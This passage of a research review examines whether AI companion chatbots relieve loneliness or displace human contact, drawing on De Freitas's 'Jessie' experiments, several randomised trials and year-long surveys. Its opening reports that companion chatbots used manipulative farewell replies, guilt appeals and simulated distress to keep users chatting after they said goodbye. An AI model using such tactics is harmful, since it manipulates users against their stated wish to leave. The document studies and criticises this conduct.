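The tactics work, at least briefly. In an experiment with 1,161 people, participants chatted with Jessie for fifteen minutes, said goodbye and received either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies. After the polite farewell, they stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages. The most effective reply was the mildest: "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." People who received it stayed for an average of 98 seconds, about 82 seconds longer, and sent 3.60 messages. The abstract's claim of "up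 to 14×" more engagement refers to messages, though the printed averages give a ratio of nearly 16.

In the mediation analysis, curiosity and anger accounted for the extra engagement, while enjoyment did not. Among the people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. The experiment did not measure loneliness, so it can't show whether a companion that tries to keep people from leaving still makes them feel less lonely.

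### Attachment, and caring for the chatbot

The qualities that make people feel heard may also make a companion hard to give up. In the attachment paper, De Freitas argues that users treat AI companions much as they treat people they depend on. They keep the companion close, grieve when they lose it, turn to it for comfort and draw confidence from it in other parts of their lives, though De Freitas concedes that the evidence for the last of these is tentative. In one survey, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. De Freitas calls the apps "hyper attachment objects" because they seem empathetic, validating and non-judgemental, and are available at any hour.

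De Freitas describes a mechanism that Bloom's argument does not include. A companion that seems hurt or needy may draw on the user's urge to look after others, so that leaving means both losing a comfort and abandoning someone who appears to need help. The app could then displace friends and family even if it did nothing to dull loneliness, because the user would give it care that would have gone to them. De Freitas proposes keeping the validation and constant availability but removing the guilt appeals and simulated distress.

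The farewell experiment gives this idea little support so far. Guilt explained none of the extra engagement, and "I exist solely for you", the most direct appeal to be looked after, had the weakest effect of the five replies. De Freitas predicts that such appeals will work better on people who are already attached, whereas these participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes.

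## From one week to a year: does the relief last, and does it answer displacement?

De Freitas and colleagues' longest experiment, Study 4, lasted a week, from April 9 to 15, 2024. One group talked to the caring GPT-4 version of Jessie for fifteen minutes a day. A control group only rated its loneliness once a day, which took about a minute and a half. To give Jessie a memory, GPT-4 updated a summary of up to 200 words about each user after every ten messages from that person, and Jessie could draw on it the next day.

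De Freitas and colleagues analysed the 314 chatbot users and 362 control participants who completed all seven days. Loneliness averaged 36.64 before a session and 30.74 after it, a drop of 5.9 points (d = 0.20), and it fell significantly every day. They had wondered whether people would tire of Jessie, as users of an older chatbot, Mitsuku, had. The drop was largest on the first day, then held steady over the other six.

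A third group of 246 people only imagined the week and predicted their loneliness before and after each session. They expected an average drop of 4.4 points, so they underestimated the relief by much less than people had in Study 3. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT's popularity had raised expectations in the meantime.

### Loneliness also fell without the chatbot

If the relief builds up, it should appear in the loneliness ratings people gave before each session. Someone who still benefits from yesterday's conversation starts today less lonely, so chatbot users' pre-session ratings should fall faster than the control group's.

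De Freitas and colleagues do not report a trend for those starting scores, but their coefficients imply one. In their model of the chatbot users, loneliness after a session fell by 0.92 points a day, and the gap between before and after shrank by 0.43 points a day. Loneliness before a session must therefore have fallen by 1.35 points a day (0.92 + 0.43), compared with 1.42 in the control group. From the first day to the last, the starting scores fell by about 8 points for people who talked to Jessie and 8.5 for people who only answered the questions.

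The researchers attribute this shared decline to the study's design and suggest that participants may have found the daily check-ins caring. People may also give milder answers as they repeat the same questionnaire. Without a control group, it would have been easy to credit the chatbot with the whole decline.

The average loneliness scores also suggest that most or all of the relief was gone by the next day. The control group averaged 37.13 on day 2, 34.99 on day 3 and 33.12 on day 5. Chatbot users averaged 36.64 before their sessions, so at that point they were apparently no less lonely than people who had no chatbot. Right after a session, they were less lonely than the control group on all seven days, and significantly so on four.

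The published coefficients are slightly inconsistent. A second model, which compares the after-session scores with the control group, implies that those scores fell by 1.35 points a day rather than 0.92. In that case, the starting scores fell by about 1.8 points a day, and chatbot users would have gained about two points on the control group by the end of the week. That would be a small build-up, but the researchers report no test of it. These results clearly show only momentary reductions, the narrower claim in the journal abstract.

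More people dropped out of the chatbot group (23%) than the control group (14%), probably because the chatbot group had twenty minutes of work a day. Anyone who found the conversations pointless had good reason to leave, which could make the average relief look larger than it was. De Freitas and colleagues got similar results when they matched the two groups on demographics and when they repeated the analysis with the dropouts included. The second check is more reassuring, because matching on demographics does not reveal who disliked the chatbot.

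### Trials of two to four weeks

Four other randomised trials ran for longer. *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026) and *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared using an AI companion with other daily activities. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, gave all participants ChatGPT and varied how they used it. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had regular ChatGPT users give up AI.

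| Trial | People | Length | Groups | Result for loneliness | Measure of human contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 296 | 2 weeks | Chatbot, fellow student or journal | Fell only with a fellow student | None reported, but one group texted a person |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | 3 weeks | Replika or word games | No significant difference | Participants' opinion of the effect on their relationships |
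| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 4 weeks | Text or voice, with set or free topics | Small differences between groups | Questionnaire about socialising |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 | 2 weeks | No AI for 14 days or for one day | Fell more in the 14-day group | Surveys and daily reports |

Neither trial of a companion found that it reduced loneliness over several weeks. This does not contradict Study 4, because the trials measured loneliness as a general condition, not in the minutes after a chat. Li and colleagues did find a short-term benefit. Students felt less negative after talking to their chatbot, Sam, than after writing a one-sentence journal entry. But on day 15, those who had talked to Sam were no less lonely than those who had kept a journal.

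Li and colleagues' result also casts doubt on the idea that feeling heard is enough. They designed Sam to listen, validate feelings and check in, and it expressed more empathy than the human partners did, according to UBC News. Ruo-Ning Li, the lead author, suggests that people also need to give support, which they can't do with a chatbot. Students were more likely to return a partner's empathy when the partner was a person, which fits this explanation, though the trial did not test it.

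A simpler explanation may be that the human partner, another first-year student at the start of university, could become a friend. Students paired with a person were the most likely to keep texting after the study ended. In Study 3, by contrast, the partner was a stranger whom the participant would probably never meet again. That may be why a person and a chatbot did about equally well after fifteen minutes but not after two weeks.

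Guingrich and Graziano's null result is weaker evidence. They analysed 78 people who used Replika and 77 who played word games such as Wordle. With groups of that size, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if d is about 0.45 or more, over twice the effect of a single session in Study 4. They could easily have missed a modest lasting benefit or a modest harm.

The MIT and OpenAI trial is larger, but all 981 participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Average loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the four weeks. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both declines, since no group went without a chatbot.

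The researchers could compare only different ways of using a chatbot. People assigned to a voice version ended up slightly less lonely than people assigned to text, and people assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than people who chose their own. The coefficients were only 0.03 or 0.04. The models also adjust for how long people talked, which depended on the version they got, so the comparison does not rest purely on random assignment.

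The trial is better known for finding that people who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier at the end and socialised less, even after the researchers accounted for where they had started. But the researchers didn't assign the amount of use, which ranged from about 1 to 28 minutes a day. Someone whose month went badly may have seen less of their friends and talked to ChatGPT more. In Study 4, by contrast, people who sent Jessie more messages felt slightly more relief (p = .046). That correlation doesn't show cause either, since people who enjoy a conversation tend to keep it going.

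### Do people see less of each other?

Zhao and colleagues' trial comes closest to testing whether chatbots replace human company. They installed a browser extension that blocked 36 AI services for fourteen days in one group and one day in the other. Relative to the one-day group, the fourteen-day group's loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations (p = .028), and their reported frequency of in-person interactions rose by 0.18 standard deviations.

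According to the abstract, they also spent significantly more time socialising. But the overall estimate for time is not significant (p = .077), although the gap between the groups widened as the days went by.

About 84% of these participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and only about 3% of the conversations they shared concerned relationships or personal reflection, so these were not people with AI companions. Zhao and colleagues propose that AI displaces the small exchanges that come with asking for help. In 7.7% of written answers, participants described turning to people for what they would otherwise have asked AI, such as asking a relative for a recipe. This displacement does not depend on a chatbot relieving loneliness, so it differs from the kind Bloom describes.

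Three things warrant caution about the trial. Participants knew which group they were in, and those who had just given up AI for two weeks might expect to report a fuller social life. If AI was simply taking up time people would have spent with others, heavier daily users should have benefited more from stopping, but they did not. The difference in loneliness also persisted two weeks after the trial, when usage data showed no significant difference in ChatGPT use between the groups. If current AI use were the cause, the groups' loneliness levels should have converged, though the break may have changed people's habits or friendships.

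The trial also included only people willing to go without AI for $40 a week. That probably excluded the most attached users, the people the displacement worry is mostly about.

One result from Guingrich and Graziano bears more directly on Bloom's worry that a companion weakens the urge to seek people out. They asked participants how much they wanted company, support or someone to talk to "right now". After one week, the Replika group averaged 1.95 on a five-point scale and the word-game group averaged 1.46. The difference was similar after two weeks but had disappeared by day 21.

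So the companion did not reduce the desire for company, and may have increased it for a while. That is somewhat encouraging, but people who want company don't always seek it, and a person might want to talk because the chatbot had left them unsatisfied. These participants were also paid recruits with little attachment to Replika. Four weeks after the trial, only 22% of those who replied had continued using it, while 62% of the other group had kept playing word games.

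### Following users for a year

Long-term evidence comes from surveys, in which people choose how much to use a chatbot. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over twelve months. People who increased their social use of chatbots later reported feeling more emotionally isolated, and people who felt isolated went on to use chatbots more.

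The first finding rests on a single question. When Folk and Dunn used a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use no longer predicted feeling disconnected. They call the analysis exploratory and urge caution. Both measures reflect how connected people feel, not how much time they spend with others. Folk told 404 Media that the results would fit a trade-off in which "you talk to AI instead of a person", but warned against calling it a spiral, because other changes in someone's life could cause both loneliness and chatbot use.

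Zhang and colleagues did measure time with others in their year-long study of Character.AI users. Heavier users spent less time with people in person (β = −0.17), and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as support for displacement, but they asked about time with others only in the second survey, so they cannot tell whether the chatbot use or the lack of company came first.

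Chatbot use in the first survey had almost no direct association with well-being in the second (β = −0.03, p = .509). The two were linked only through how much people were using chatbots by the second survey. Of the 1,182 people in the first survey, 439 returned for the second. The researchers applied a statistical correction for this, but it cannot fully replace the missing answers.

In an earlier study, *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, much the same team (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users once. They asked how many close friends and family members users had, but not how often users saw them. People with smaller circles were more likely to name companionship as their main reason for using the service, and people who named it had lower well-being. More intense use in general went with higher well-being.

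The simplest explanation is that people with few friends look for company where they can find it. The survey found no evidence that using chatbots for companionship made a small social circle better or worse for well-being. The headline of Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), the university's own account of the survey, is therefore stronger than a single round of questions can support.

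### What the authors and their critics say

De Freitas and colleagues write in the working paper that the effect of much longer use "remains an open question". They nonetheless present AI companions as a possible "scalable tool for loneliness reduction", noting that basic versions are usually free and that people in remote areas or with limited mobility can use them. The possibilities they list for future research on human relationships are mostly hopeful, such as that companions might reduce social anxiety or make people better at talking to strangers. They also mention that chatbots may affect how willing people are to have similar conversations with humans, but don't say whether they would increase or reduce that willingness.

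Some evidence supports the hopeful view. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes an experiment in which Folk's coauthor Elizabeth Dunn and two colleagues asked people to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Those who practised it with AI were more likely to have it than those who used AI for something irrelevant. But the researchers had directed these people towards a particular conversation with a particular person, which fifteen minutes of chatting with Jessie about one's day does not do.

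Dunn accepts that chatbots make people feel better in the moment, as her own experiments have found. But she objects that this is "the easy thing to test" and is little evidence of long-term effects. She compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving but should not replace proper food. On this view, a chatbot's value depends largely on what other company a person has. Li and colleagues make a similar point about their own trial, noting that students are surrounded by potential friends, while an isolated elderly person may not be.

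According to Dunn, it is still unknown whether chatbots help severely lonely people. Even if the loneliest users improve most after a chat, that would not be enough to show that the chatbot helped, because unusually high loneliness scores tend to fall anyway. Researchers would need to compare these users with equally lonely people who had no chatbot.

Nicholas Epley, a psychologist who studies conversation, is more dismissive. He told Fortune (2026) that talking to a chatbot creates no meaningful connection because it doesn't make people feel known, since "there's nothing there". The people who felt heard by Jessie in Study 5 would probably have disagreed, at least at the time. Epley may still be right about connection that lasts beyond the conversation, which the experiment did not measure.

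Anat Perry, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, worries that an agreeable companion won't push people the way a friend would. In Laine Perfas (2026), *When lonely hearts turn to AI*, a Harvard podcast on which De Freitas was also a guest, Perry says that people sometimes need a friend to tell them to get out of bed, or that they owe someone an apology. On this view, a user could lose both the urge to reconnect and the friends who would have pushed them to do it.

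A companion could in principle do some of that pushing. Zhang and colleagues suggest designing companions to join conversations and activities with a user's friends and family. Companies whose apps already pressure users not to say goodbye would be hard to persuade to do this.
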